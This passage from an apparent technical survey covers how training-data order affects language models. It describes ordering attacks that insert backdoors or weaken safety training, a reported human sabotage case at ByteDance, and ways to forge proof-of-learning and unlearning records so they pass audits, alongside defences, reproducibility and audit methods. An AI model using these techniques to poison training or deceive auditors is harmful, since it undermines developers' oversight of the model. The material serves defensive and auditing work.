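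Training in a single pass over the data also gives some protection against the black-box attack, which needs a first epoch to collect examples. The protection is only partial, because someone who controls the storage could read the data before training begins. The safety-text experiment by Lu, Tang and Cavallaro suggests that such a person could make a model less safe just by moving its safety text earlier in training, although the effect may be small in a long pretraining run.

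### A reported case of sabotage

There seems to be no confirmed case of an ordering attack outside research. The closest reported case is at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, which confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for "maliciously" interfering with AI training (Fortune, 2024). One of several allegations in that case concerns the shuffle seed.

Two years later, former colleagues published a longer account under their own names. 虎嗅网's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, summarizes it. The colleagues allege that the intern replaced the shuffle's fixed random seed with the current time, so that nobody could replay a faulty run and find the cause. They also allege more direct sabotage, such as changing the optimizer so that updates increased the loss.

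The former intern rejects the label "poisoning" and describes only stopping or freezing another intern's jobs, about five times in ten days. A court found a breach of contract and awarded ByteDance 500,000 yuan. According to 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), ByteDance has appealed and the case is still open. The same article reports that background checks on three of the witnesses found links to ByteDance. These links support the witnesses' identities but not their technical claims.

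The shuffle was allegedly seeded from the clock to hide other faults by making them impossible to reproduce. Even if this is true, it isn't an ordering attack, because the shuffle is still random. The case suggests that a person who can edit the training code has more direct ways to do damage than choosing an order.

### Committing to a seed in advance

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers should be able to show where the randomness behind their batches came from. One way is for the developer to derive the whole order from a long random seed and publish a cryptographic hash of that seed before training. The hash is a short fingerprint that reveals nothing useful about the seed but would change if the seed did. A second hash covers the shuffling code and the list of examples in their stored order. Once the developer reveals the seed, anyone with the code and the list can recompute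 the order and compare it with the training log.

A commitment doesn't stop a dishonest developer from trying many seeds before committing to one. In the averaging example with fifty 0s and fifty 1s, about one shuffle in 1,700 ends with ten 1s in a row. With a learning rate of 0.1, that ending moves the final θ from 0.5 to about 0.81. A computer can try 1,700 seeds in almost no time, because it only has to shuffle a list. The remedy is to combine the developer's seed with a public random number that nobody can know until after the commitment, such as the result of a later lottery draw.

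The list of examples must also be fixed before anyone knows the final seed. Otherwise, an attacker could rearrange the list so that the agreed shuffle produces a harmful order. The seed must be long, because an attacker could hash all of the about 4.3 billion possible values of a 32-bit seed to find the one that matches.

These steps fix the order in which the examples should arrive, but they don't prove that the model received them in that order.

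### Checking the batches

Counting how often each example appears in an epoch detects replacement, as long as the count covers every batch. A spot check could easily miss it, because the backdoor experiment needed only ten batches of 32 images. That is 320 images, compared with 500,000 in the ten epochs of normal training before them. Counting doesn't detect reordering or regrouping, because both use every example once.

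A good way to detect regrouping is to compare each batch with what random sampling would produce, since batches full of one class or of unusually hard examples stand out. Reordering the batches leaves each one looking normal, so the developer has to examine the sequence. One method is to measure the loss of every batch on a single fixed model and correlate it with the batch's position. With 390 batches in random order, the correlation will usually be between −0.1 and 0.1, while batches sorted from easy to hard give a correlation close to 1. But a sequence that alternates between easy and hard batches can also have a correlation near zero, so the developer needs to compare neighbouring batches as well.

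A small number of carefully chosen batches is much harder to find this way. If the test flags one random batch in 1,000, a run of 450,000 updates will produce about 450 false alarms. The attacker can also choose images that match the usual mix of classes and losses, since the test can detect only the properties it measures.

A strange pattern may also come from an ordinary bug. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) searched public code and found 290 files, 2.6% of those it compared, that formed the batches first and shuffled them afterwards. The same examples can then stay in the same batch throughout training. In the paper's tests, an auditor could detect this mistake from the noisy gradients of a privacy-protecting training method only under the most generous assumptions about what the auditor could control. Developers are therefore much better off checking the batches directly than inferring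 the order from its effects.

### Separating storage from sampling

A compromised storage system has much less power if it can't choose what to send. The training program can draw the order itself, request each example by its identifier, and check the example's hash when it arrives. The storage system can still refuse or delay requests. Delays can change the order if the data loader uses whichever batch is ready first, as some do, so the loader has to wait for the next batch in the order.

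This separation fails if one person can change both parts or the training program. Federated learning can't use it, because each client stores its own data and draws its own batches. For an ordinary training run, it is the most useful of these defences against an outside attacker, since it blocks all three kinds of interference and needs no statistical judgement. Hashing an example takes very little time compared with training on it.

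## Recording and replaying a training run

Researchers can check the order of training examples after training only if they have a record of it. Their goal determines how complete the record must be, because "we reproduced the run" can mean three things.

| Goal | What it requires | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| The same parameters, bit for bit | The same starting state, the same batches in the same order, and arithmetic that rounds in the same way | Finding faults in software or hardware |
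| The same score, within run-to-run variance | The same data and recipe, and an estimate of the spread between runs | Checking that a recipe works |
| The same scientific conclusion | New runs with other seeds, and preferably other models and datasets | Deciding whether to believe a general claim |

Matching every bit of the original run is the hardest goal, but it adds no support for a general claim. If one method beat another because of a lucky shuffle, an exact replay will reproduce the same misleading result. Exact replay is most useful for debugging. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues) describes a system that compares two runs operation by operation and finds the first result that differs by even one bit. Once ordinary rounding differences are under control, that mismatch is strong evidence of a fault. The system diagnosed over twenty problems in ByteDance's training jobs, including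 some that existing checks had missed.

Chang and colleagues counted a new run's score as matching if it differed from the mean of three old runs by at most twice the standard deviation expected for that gap. Across runs of one recipe, the average benchmark score had a standard deviation of 0.58 points, so the gap has a standard deviation of √(1 + 1/3) × 0.58 = 0.67 points. The old mean was 57.9%. Two reruns from one of the original seeds scored 58.1% and 57.8%, so both passed.

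Sources differ on what "reproducible" means. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to the company's training software, uses it for runs with the same seed, settings, hardware and software, and treats bitwise determinism as a separate goal. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) calls exact repetition on one machine "deterministic" and uses "reproducible" only for exact repetition on different hardware.

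### What a record of the order must contain

A seed doesn't itself record the order of the training data, and changing it can also change the sequences the model trains on. For example, if three documents, AAA, BB and CCC, are packed in that order into sequences of four tokens, the result is AAAB and BCCC. If a new seed puts CCC first, the result is CCCA and AABB, neither of which appeared under the old seed. The software used to train PolyPythias packs documents this way, so a list of document positions wouldn't describe its batches without the packing rules. Van der Wal and colleagues published the tokenised, shuffled data for every seed, so others don't have to regenerate it.

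The same seed can also produce different orders. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU generate three different sequences of random numbers from one seed. The order can also change between runs if the shuffle's seed is derived from a source's name using Python's built-in hash function, because the function's output for the same text can change each time the program starts.

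To let someone else rebuild the order, a developer should save:

- the dataset version, with a hash of every file and the order in which the program reads the files
- the tokeniser and the packing rules, including sequence length and separators
- the permutation itself, or the exact code, library versions and seed that produce it
- the number of devices and data-loading workers, the batch size, and the rule for dividing examples among devices
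- the data loader's position at every checkpoint
- every batch that training skipped or repeated, with the number of the update

Saving the permutation is safer than relying on code and a seed to regenerate it, and it takes little space. A Pythia run has 143,000 batches of 1,024 sequences, or about 146 million sequences. Storing a four-byte index for each sequence takes about 0.6 GB, while the tokens take about 600 GB at two bytes each. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) wrote the training examples to disk in their shuffled order, so the files record the order.

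The loader's position may consist of several values. OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, draws documents from several sources and packs them into sequences during training. Its checkpoints record how many documents it has used from each source, how many passes it has made over each source, the state of the random generator that picks the next source, and the contents of the partly filled sequence. *Zephon* (2026), a paper on data loaders, explains that if a loader can't restore such a state directly, it has to replay its work from the start, which takes longer the further training has gone.

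Skipped updates are easy to forget when replaying a training run. OPEN-1B's training program skips five updates whenever the gradient is unusually large. This happened twice in the original run, so a replay without this rule would make ten extra updates.

### Why grouping changes a sum

Even a perfect record of the batches doesn't guarantee the same parameters, because rounding makes a sum depend on how the hardware groups its terms. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals.

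Rounding errors depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers, so a chip that always adds in the same order always makes the same errors. Runs diverge when the GPU's cores add their parts to a shared total as soon as they finish, because the order in which they finish varies. In language models, this mainly affects the calculation of gradients for attention.

A kernel is a program that performs one operation on the GPU. A deterministic kernel makes the GPU's cores add their parts of a total in a fixed order, so some cores have to wait. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *DASH* that this slows the gradient calculation in a widely used attention program by up to 37.9%. Much of the waiting came from poor scheduling, with several cores needing the same total at once. Starting each core on a different block of work made the deterministic version up to 1.28 times as fast as before.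 Making other operations deterministic usually slows them only slightly when batches are large.

An order that is fixed on one set of machines may still differ on another. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) split a model across four GPUs instead of two, which divided its sums differently and changed some of the tokens it predicted. With 4-bit arithmetic, 18 times as many predictions changed as with 16-bit. Repeating the two-GPU run gave identical results, so a test on unchanged hardware would have missed the problem.

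CertiSum makes sums independent of order by avoiding intermediate rounding. If a running total has enough digits to hold every partial sum exactly, adding the numbers in any order gives the same answer. In the 4-bit training tested, the usual 32-bit total had enough digits for 99.2% of the matrix-multiplication results examined. CertiSum keeps the fast result where it can prove that no rounding occurred, and computes the rest exactly. In tests lasting 200 updates, it produced identical training states on AMD and NVIDIA chips.

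| Approach | What can change without changing the result | Reported extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic mode of Megatron Core, a training library | Nothing | 2% |
| CertiSum | The number of GPUs, or AMD for NVIDIA chips | 12–61% on larger inputs |
| OPEN-1B | The number of GPUs, or the type of processor | 420–580% |

These figures come from different models and machines, so they are only roughly comparable. Rhyner and colleagues also note that Donaghy and colleagues claim their method works for any number of devices but don't report replaying a run on a different number. Much of OPEN-1B's training used 8-bit arithmetic to limit the slowdown. By the end, the model's loss differed by about 0.2 nats (the usual unit of language-model loss) from that of an ordinary 16-bit run on the same batches.

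### When the size of the batch changes the arithmetic

GPU software often chooses how to split a sum based on how many examples it is processing. The same example can therefore produce slightly different outputs in a small batch and a large one, even if each calculation is repeatable. Batch-invariant kernels prevent this by fixing the order of addition for each example.

The problem matters most in reinforcement learning of language models, where one program usually writes the answers and another trains on them. If the two programs add numbers in different orders, they assign different probabilities to the same answer, so training is no longer quite on-policy. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) removes the mismatch by using the same tree-shaped order of addition in both programs, however many GPUs the model is split across.

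The overhead of batch-invariant kernels has fallen quickly. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts it at about 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's first version and 34% for a later one. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) kept more of the fast kernels and fixed only the values that make kernel choice depend on the batch, which added 4–17% to the time per token. In its reinforcement learning test, training stayed stable when the probabilities matched exactly, while the run with standard settings collapsed. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a large Chinese model, describes batch-invariant, deterministic kernels for pretraining, later training and use, and reports minimal overhead.

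### A job that resumes in the wrong place

Long runs crash often. *MoFa* (2025) cites Meta's training run for the largest Llama 3 model, which had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs. After a crash, the job resumes from its last checkpoint, and it can easily restore the model correctly but the data loader incorrectly.

Suppose a training run is meant to make one pass over 10,000 batches. It crashes at update 6,200, and the last checkpoint is from update 6,000. It should resume from that checkpoint with batch 6,001. The table shows what happens if it makes 4,000 more updates with the loader in the wrong state.

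| State of the loader after the restart | Data used twice | Data never used |
|---|---|---|
| Back at batch 1 | 4,000 batches | 4,000 batches |
| 200 batches behind the model | 200 batches | 200 batches |
| At the start of a new shuffle | about 24% of examples | about 24% of examples |

The 24% arises because the restored model had been trained on 60% of the examples by update 6,000, and the new shuffle independently selects 40% of all the examples for the rest of the run.

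If the loader is 200 batches behind, the training loss dips at the restart and returns to its old trend 200 updates later, while the loss on held-out text doesn't dip. The dip can be large. Chang and colleagues found that small models had a loss about 0.30 nats lower on the 50 batches they had just been trained on than on batches from other orders.

A reset to batch 1 can be harder to detect, because the model last trained on those batches 6,000 updates earlier and may have forgotten most of their details. A new shuffle mixes familiar examples into every later batch, which can lower the training loss slightly for the rest of the run and be mistaken for progress. Omitting data causes no dip in the loss. The fault may not show in the final score either, since Chai and Xiong found that training on repeated tokens can help nearly as much as training on fresh ones. But if the developer had saved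 the best data for the last 4,000 batches, a reset to batch 1 means the model never trains on it.

Logs are much more reliable than the loss curve. The training program can log a hash of each batch's example identifiers, taken in order. After the crash, the job repeats updates 6,001 to 6,200, and their hashes should match those from the first attempt. OPEN-1B's training ran in seven segments, and the team checked each restart by comparing hashes on the repeated updates. If the arithmetic isn't exactly reproducible, the parameters may differ slightly between attempts, but the batch hashes should still match and the losses should be very close.

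Restarting on a different number of GPUs can cause the same fault. Suppose a loader assigns examples in turn to eight GPUs, and each GPU has used 1,000 when the job stops. If the job resumes on 16 GPUs and each skips its first 1,000 examples, the loader skips 16,000 examples, although the model has trained on only 8,000. If it resumes on four GPUs, it repeats 4,000 examples. OPEN-1B avoids this by numbering all the sequences in one global order before dividing them among the GPUs.

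Replaying a run exactly requires restoring the rest of the training state as well as the batches. *ReplayAudit* (2026) achieved exact replay on matching machines by restoring the random generators, the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule, and by using deterministic kernels. Some checkpoints contain only the model, so resuming from one resets the optimizer's running averages and changes the next updates even when the batches are correct.

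If the developer finds a loader fault late, the only way to get the intended run is to return to the checkpoint before the restart and train again from there. If that would take too much computation, the developer can train on the omitted examples at the end and record the change, though those examples will then come later than intended.

### Why reruns match in score but not in detail

The reruns by Chang and colleagues passed the test on average scores, but they differed in which prompts they refused almost as much as models trained with different seeds did. Dufour and colleagues' image generators likewise had different weights but nearly the same average quality.

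Rounding differences can lead two runs to different parameters that do about equally well on average. Individual answers change, but many of the changes cancel out in the score. Suppose two models disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 questions, and on each of these exactly one model is right, with equal chances for both. Their scores will typically differ by only about 32 questions (√1,000), or 0.3 percentage points.

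The divergence can be much smaller in a short stage. When Chang and colleagues repeated the safety training of one pretrained model with identical seeds, the two results were only 19% as far apart as results from different safety-training seeds. A developer who can't replay pretraining exactly can still save the pretrained checkpoint and repeat the later stages from there, with a good chance of getting similar behaviour.

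### What open releases allow others to replay

Many open-weight models, such as Qwen and Kimi, are released without their full training data. Outsiders can run and fine-tune them, but can't look up which examples a model was trained on before a sudden rise in loss, or plot how well it retained each part of its training.

Pythia and OLMo come with their training data, code and intermediate checkpoints as well as weights. Researchers can read the batches for the PolyPythias runs directly from the published files, but may have to reconstruct them for other releases. Chang and colleagues did this for models trained with OLMo's code. The release had no settings file, so they worked out the settings from the code and generated the order from the seed. They checked the result against the models' loss, which is lower on recently seen batches. They used two orders, but had no released model with which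 to check one of them. A published list of batches, or even a hash of the order, would have made most of this work unnecessary.

OPEN-1B goes further by publishing a checkpoint every 100 updates, a hash for every update, and tools for replaying any single update on other hardware. However, the arithmetic library it relies on is proprietary. The slow arithmetic also limited training to 400 billion tokens, a tenth as many as for the similar-sized OLMo 2 1B. OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B.

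## Using data order to verify claims about a model

A developer who kept the data order can also check some claims without replaying the training. The order leaves a faint trace in the trained model, and this trace usually remains in modified copies. If a company says it built its own chatbot, the developer of an open model can test whether the chatbot is a copy of that model.

### Testing whether one model derives from another

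In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) base such a test on the recency effect. They call the trace palimpsestic memorisation, after reused parchment on which the older writing still shows faintly under the new. Early experiments on the Pythia models suggested that memorisation didn't depend on order, but *Position* reports that later work with better methods found that it does.

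The test has four steps.

1. Draw a random sample of examples from the original training run, with their positions.
2. Measure the log-probability that the suspect model gives to each one.
3. Subtract the log-probability from an unrelated reference model, to correct for difficulty.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the results and the positions. It is 1 if the two rankings match exactly and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

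In a sample of five examples, rank 5 is the text whose probability under the suspect model is highest relative to its probability under the reference model.

| Position in the original run | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank in the suspect model | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The rank correlation is 0.9. The p-value is the probability of a match at least this good if the suspect model is unrelated to the original run. Five examples have 120 possible orders, and a random shuffle makes them all equally likely, regardless of how the suspect model ranks the texts. One order matches its ranking perfectly and four differ by a single swap of neighbours, so the p-value is exactly 5/120, or about 4.2%. The calculation requires no assumptions about the data or how the suspect model works.

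Real correlations are small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. With 100,000 examples, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.003, so a correlation of 0.02 is more than six standard deviations from zero.

The p-value is meaningless if the developer lies about the training order. For example, the developer could sort the examples by the suspect model's probabilities and claim that this was the training order. A judge should therefore ask for a hash of the order, and the developer must have published that hash before the suspect model appeared.

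Kuditipudi and colleagues tested over 40 models derived from Pythia and OLMo. They report p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or less in all but six cases, although their detailed tables contain seven higher values. Most of these seven are still strong evidence of the model's origin. The test found little or no evidence for only three models, all of them small and badly damaged by fine-tuning. Their loss on pretraining text was 4.5 to 5.6, compared with about 3 for the original models, so hiding a model's origin this way may require damaging the model this badly. For models unrelated to the training orders tested, the p-values were all above 0.1, as they should usually be.

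The test also revealed a probable labelling error. According to its documentation, one Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters was trained on a version of the dataset without duplicates. Its probabilities did not correlate with the order of that version, but they did correlate with the order of the full dataset, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

A good reference model makes the test much more sensitive. In one comparison using 20 million tokens, the p-value was 0.21 without a reference and 8 × 10⁻²⁰ with a model trained on nearly the same data in another order. If the suspect model returns only text, the tester can estimate the probabilities from its answers. A developer who doesn't want to publish the whole dataset could reveal the order of one part, such as the Wikipedia pages, and let an outsider run the test on that part.

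A low p-value shows that the suspect model depends on the original run, but not how. A company that trained a model from scratch on Pythia's published batches, in their published order, would also get a low p-value without having copied any parameters.

### When only the text is available

Kuditipudi and colleagues also propose two tests for when the developer has some text but can't query the model that wrote it. The first counts how many eight-token sequences the text shares with each training batch, then correlates the counts with the order of the batches. It needs a lot of text. For a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, the median p-value was 0.025 with 1.28 million tokens and 0.0003 with 19.2 million. The test might help estimate how much of a platform's text comes from a model, but not whether the model wrote a few particular posts.

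In the second test, the developer repeats the last part of training several times on reshuffled data, then checks whether the text is more probable under the original model than under these copies. For tiny models trained on children's stories, repeating the last 2% of training gave p-values below 0.001 from 320 tokens. For a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with two copies, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014, but the middle half of the results ranged from 0.000001 to 0.06. These p-values are approximate because they assume normally distributed scores. The test is easier to defeat than the one that queries the model. In the tiny models, it lost its power after fine-tuning on as little as 1% as much data as was used in pretraining.

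### Recomputing parts of a training run

A developer may also have to prove how it trained its own model. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed a record for settling disputes over who trained a model and for checking work done by hired computers. The trainer saves the parameters at regular intervals, lists the examples in every batch, and stores hashes of those examples along with the training settings. It then signs the record and can have it timestamped.

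The auditor loads a saved checkpoint, trains on the listed batches and compares the result with the next checkpoint. To allow for hardware nondeterminism, the auditor accepts any result within a set distance of that checkpoint. To save computation, the auditor repeats only the intervals between checkpoints where the weights changed most in each epoch, since a fake record is likely to contain sudden jumps. If an epoch has 5,000 updates and the trainer saves a checkpoint every 100, checking the five intervals with the largest changes repeats 10% of the training.

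Both shortcuts let some false records pass. Suppose a cheat must explain how a parameter went from 0 to 1, and the auditor tolerates errors of 0.01. The cheat can invent 200 checkpoints that are 0.005 apart and list data that hardly moves the parameter, so every recomputed result is within the tolerance. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) found that early attacks of this kind worked only when the auditor used loose settings, but that other attacks worked across settings and required much less computation. A cheat who knows how the auditor picks updates to check can steer the auditor towards genuine ones. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can build a provably secure version without a better understanding of how deep learning optimises. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed security and scaling as unsolved.

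### Tying the order to the data

Proof-of-learning only has to stop cheats who use less computation than honest training would. A regulator who wants to know what data went into a model needs protection against a developer willing to use more computation than that. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call a method with this stronger property a proof of training data.

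In one scheme, the trainer hashes every example, combines the hashes with a 32-bit number of its choice, and hashes the result to get a seed, which fixes the initial parameters and the data order. Changing one character in one example produces a completely different order, so a dishonest trainer can't invent data afterwards to fit existing checkpoints. As with any committed seed, the trainer can still try many numbers and choose among the resulting orders, unless the seed also depends on public randomness drawn after the trainer commits.

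The auditor receives the data, code and checkpoints, and uses the recency effect to test them. A model's loss on a segment of data should drop most sharply at the checkpoint just after it trains on that segment. Testing 1% of the examples this way takes about 1.3% of the computation used for training. The auditor then reruns training on any segment that looks suspicious.

Choi and colleagues tried the scheme on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. They joined the first half of one run to the second half of another, as a dishonest trainer might do to hide the data used earlier. The parameters changed abruptly at the join, and a memory test on the later checkpoints found no trace of the segments before it. Invented checkpoints between two real ones also failed the memory test. The test could also detect when the trainer had skipped a small share of the declared data.

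Undeclared data is much harder to find, because the auditor can't measure the model's memory of examples that nobody has listed. Adding 5% of computer code to one segment made the parameters change unusually far, and retraining the segment revealed the mismatch. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments would escape detection, and that much data is enough to insert some backdoors or copyrighted books. The scheme also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model produces the data during training and so nobody can hash it in advance.

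### Removing the numerical tolerance

The auditor wouldn't need a tolerance if honest recomputation gave exactly the same parameters. Deterministic kernels achieve this on matching hardware, but an auditor often has different chips. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method in which both parties calculate in 64-bit precision and round each intermediate result to 32 bits. Their chips then disagree only when a result falls almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit values. The trainer records which way it rounded in these cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

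The method gave identical parameters on three types of NVIDIA GPU, both for an image classifier and for fine-tuning GPT-2. If the auditor's final result differs from the trainer's, they compare hashes of their checkpoints to find where the two runs first diverged. Each comparison halves the range, so ten are enough for 1,024 checkpoints, and a judge then has to repeat only the disputed part of the training.

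The auditor must still repeat the whole run, which takes 1.3 to 1.7 times the usual training time. The rounding records take up about 20 MB per update for GPT-2, or 2 TB for 100,000 updates. They also give the trainer a little freedom to choose rounding that favours one model over another. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this matters little, because differences in hardware changed their models much less than differences in data order. Their argument may not hold for long runs such as the pretraining reruns by Chang and colleagues, which diverged almost as far as runs with different seeds.

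Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, check a training run without repeating all of it. At every update, their system stores a short fingerprint of the parameters, a hash of the optimizer's state and hashes of the batch, and links each record to the previous one. It also replays randomly chosen updates during training. If it replays 1% of them, a trainer who falsifies one update has a 99% chance of escaping detection, but that chance falls below 1% if the trainer falsifies 500. The system added at most 19% to the training time of a 2-billion-parameter model.

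An auditor can search these records to check whether a test question was in the training data. The search matches hashes, so it would probably miss a reworded copy of the question. The fast version also depends on a program that runs on the trainer's machine, and Liu and Sharma have to assume that the trainer can't tamper with it.

Zero-knowledge proofs require less trust. They let an auditor check that a calculation is correct without seeing the private inputs or repeating the calculation. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that proving a training run this way is still much harder than proving a single answer from a model. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took 22 minutes for one batch of 16 images. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies such proofs to language models and can show that a hidden model has a stated loss on public text. In principle, an auditor could use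 this method to get the losses for a memory test without seeing the model's parameters.

### Privacy guarantees computed for the wrong sampler

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn from a trained model about whether a particular example was in the data. The number ε sets this limit. If ε is 1, seeing the model can change the odds that the example was included by a factor of at most about 2.7, apart from a tiny permitted chance of failure. The standard method, DP-SGD, caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to every update.

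The guarantee also depends on how the program draws its batches, because an observer learns less if they don't know which batch contained the example. Most calculations assume Poisson subsampling, in which every example independently has the same small chance of joining each batch, but most programs shuffle the data instead. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) reports that most developers who shuffle still publish the ε for Poisson subsampling.

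Shuffling gives an observer more information than Poisson subsampling does. Suppose an epoch has ten batches. If Poisson subsampling gives each example a 10% chance of being in each batch, an example has a 35% chance of missing the whole epoch. Shuffling puts each example in exactly one batch, so an observer who can rule out nine batches knows that the example was in the tenth.

*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) proved that the resulting gap in ε can be substantial, and *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) extended the proof from one epoch to many. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* measured the gap by having an attacker guess, over many runs, whether a target example had been included. If the attacker detects the example in half the runs that include it and raises a false alarm in 1% of the runs that don't, ε must be at least ln(0.5/0.01),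 or about 3.9.

| Sampling method | Batch size | Reported ε | Measured ε, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shuffle | 100 | 1.0 | 3.46 |
| Ordinary shuffle | 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.96 |
| Shuffling only part of the data at a time | – | 0.1 | 0.29 |
| Forming batches first, then shuffling them | – | 0.1 | 1.00 |

An ε of 3.46 allows the odds to change by a factor of 32 instead of 2.7. The attackers in these tests could see inside training and insert specially made gradients. An ordinary user would probably learn much less, but the guarantee is supposed to hold against the strongest attacker. Large gaps often appeared only with small batches. The figure of 0.96 doesn't confirm the guarantee for larger batches, because a better attack could produce a higher one.

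The simplest remedy is to use Poisson subsampling in both the training program and the privacy calculation. Chua and colleagues showed how to do this for large datasets by preparing the batches on many machines in parallel. *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD* (2024) instead assigns each example independently to one random batch per epoch. Models trained this way were about as accurate as those trained with shuffling, and their privacy was similar to that of Poisson subsampling in practical settings. A generalisation called random allocation puts each example in a fixed number of randomly chosen updates. *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* (2026) calls it the leading candidate to replace Poisson subsampling, partly because developers can calculate its ε exactly. An equally precise calculation for shuffling is still an open problem.

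Changing the sampler makes the reported privacy guarantee accurate, but privacy still requires a minimum amount of noise. Ertan and van Dijk prove that one shuffled epoch of M updates needs noise of at least 1/√(2 ln M) times the cap on each gradient. This minimum is 0.24 times the cap for 5,000 updates and falls only to 0.19 times the cap for a million. If 5,000 updates use less noise than this, the strongest attacker can get both false-positive and false-negative rates down to about 27%, compared with 50% for guessing. The same limit applies to Poisson subsampling, up to a constant factor.

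### What "the model without this example" means

Data attribution estimates how much a training example contributed to a model's behaviour, usually defined as how the model would differ without that example. This contribution depends on when the example was used in training. In the averaging problem, suppose θ starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and the data are nine 0s and a single 1. θ ends at 0.1 if the 1 comes last and 0.039 if it comes first, compared with 0 if the 1 is left out.

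*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* defines influence for a particular training run because an example's effect can depend on when it is used. An experiment in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) removed an example of a dog for a short period at different points in training. Removing it around update 6,000 affected what the network learned about cats most, and the most important period was different for sparrows.

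A claim about "the model without this example" could refer to a run that skips one appearance of the example, a run that skips every appearance but keeps all other data in place, or new runs on the smaller dataset in fresh random orders. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) traces the first meaning to work by Hara and colleagues. It adds that when a model generates its own data, removing an example can also change what the model collects next.

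Deleting the example from the file moves every later example forward one position, which changes all the later batches, and a seeded shuffle of the shorter list may produce an entirely different order. The developer can keep everything else in place by leaving the example in its batch and setting its gradient to zero. If the developer instead does new runs in fresh orders, they have to average enough runs to separate the example's effect from run-to-run variance.

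### Records that appear to omit an example

People sometimes have a legal right to make a company delete their data. Machine unlearning tries to remove that data's influence from a trained model. Retraining from scratch without the data would do this, but it takes a lot of computation, so a dishonest company might keep the old model and falsify the training record.

Suppose a batch contains 0 and 2, and the owner of the 2 asks the company to delete it. In the averaging problem, a batch of two 1s produces the same update. The company can replace the original batch with two 1s in the record, and an auditor who recomputes the step will find nothing wrong. In a neural network, the two updates only have to match within the auditor's tolerance. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes the same substitution in proof-of-learning records. A company could use it to deny that it had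 used someone's data.

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) concludes that neither a model's final parameters nor a record of its training can prove that a company made the model unlearn an example, because training with or without the example could produce the same record. An auditor has to verify the procedure the company followed.

Forging a training record may be difficult in practice. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) argues that suitable replacement batches are extremely rare in realistic data, so statistical tests could expose a record that contains many of them. *zkUnlearner* (2025) combines zero-knowledge proofs of deletion with defences against two known ways of finding replacements. Choi and colleagues propose using a hash of the data as the seed for its order, which prevents a forger from choosing which examples share a batch. Deleting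 an example changes the seed and therefore the order, so the old checkpoints can't pass as a run on the new data.

### Matching the evidence to the question

| Audit question | Evidence required | What the test can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Does this model derive from ours? | A random order fixed in advance, and the suspect model's probabilities on the training examples | How the model came to depend on our run, or whether anyone broke a licence |
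| Did our model write this text? | The ordered data and millions of tokens of text, or several hundred tokens and partly retrained copies | The source of a short post, especially after further fine-tuning |
| Did the developer train on the declared data? | Data, code, checkpoints, a seed tied to the data, and hardware to repeat some segments | Small amounts of undeclared data |
| Did the developer leave out a particular text? | A linked record of every update, with random replays | Reworded copies, a few false updates that no replay checked, or tampering with the recording program |
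| Does the privacy guarantee hold? | The sampling code, and a calculation for that exact sampler | Safety from stronger attacks, if the only evidence is a failed attack |
| How much did this example matter? | The recorded run, and a stated order for the run without the example | Its influence in a different order |
| Has the developer deleted this example's influence? | Proof of the deletion procedure, with an order the developer couldn't choose | Whether similar examples taught the model the same thing |
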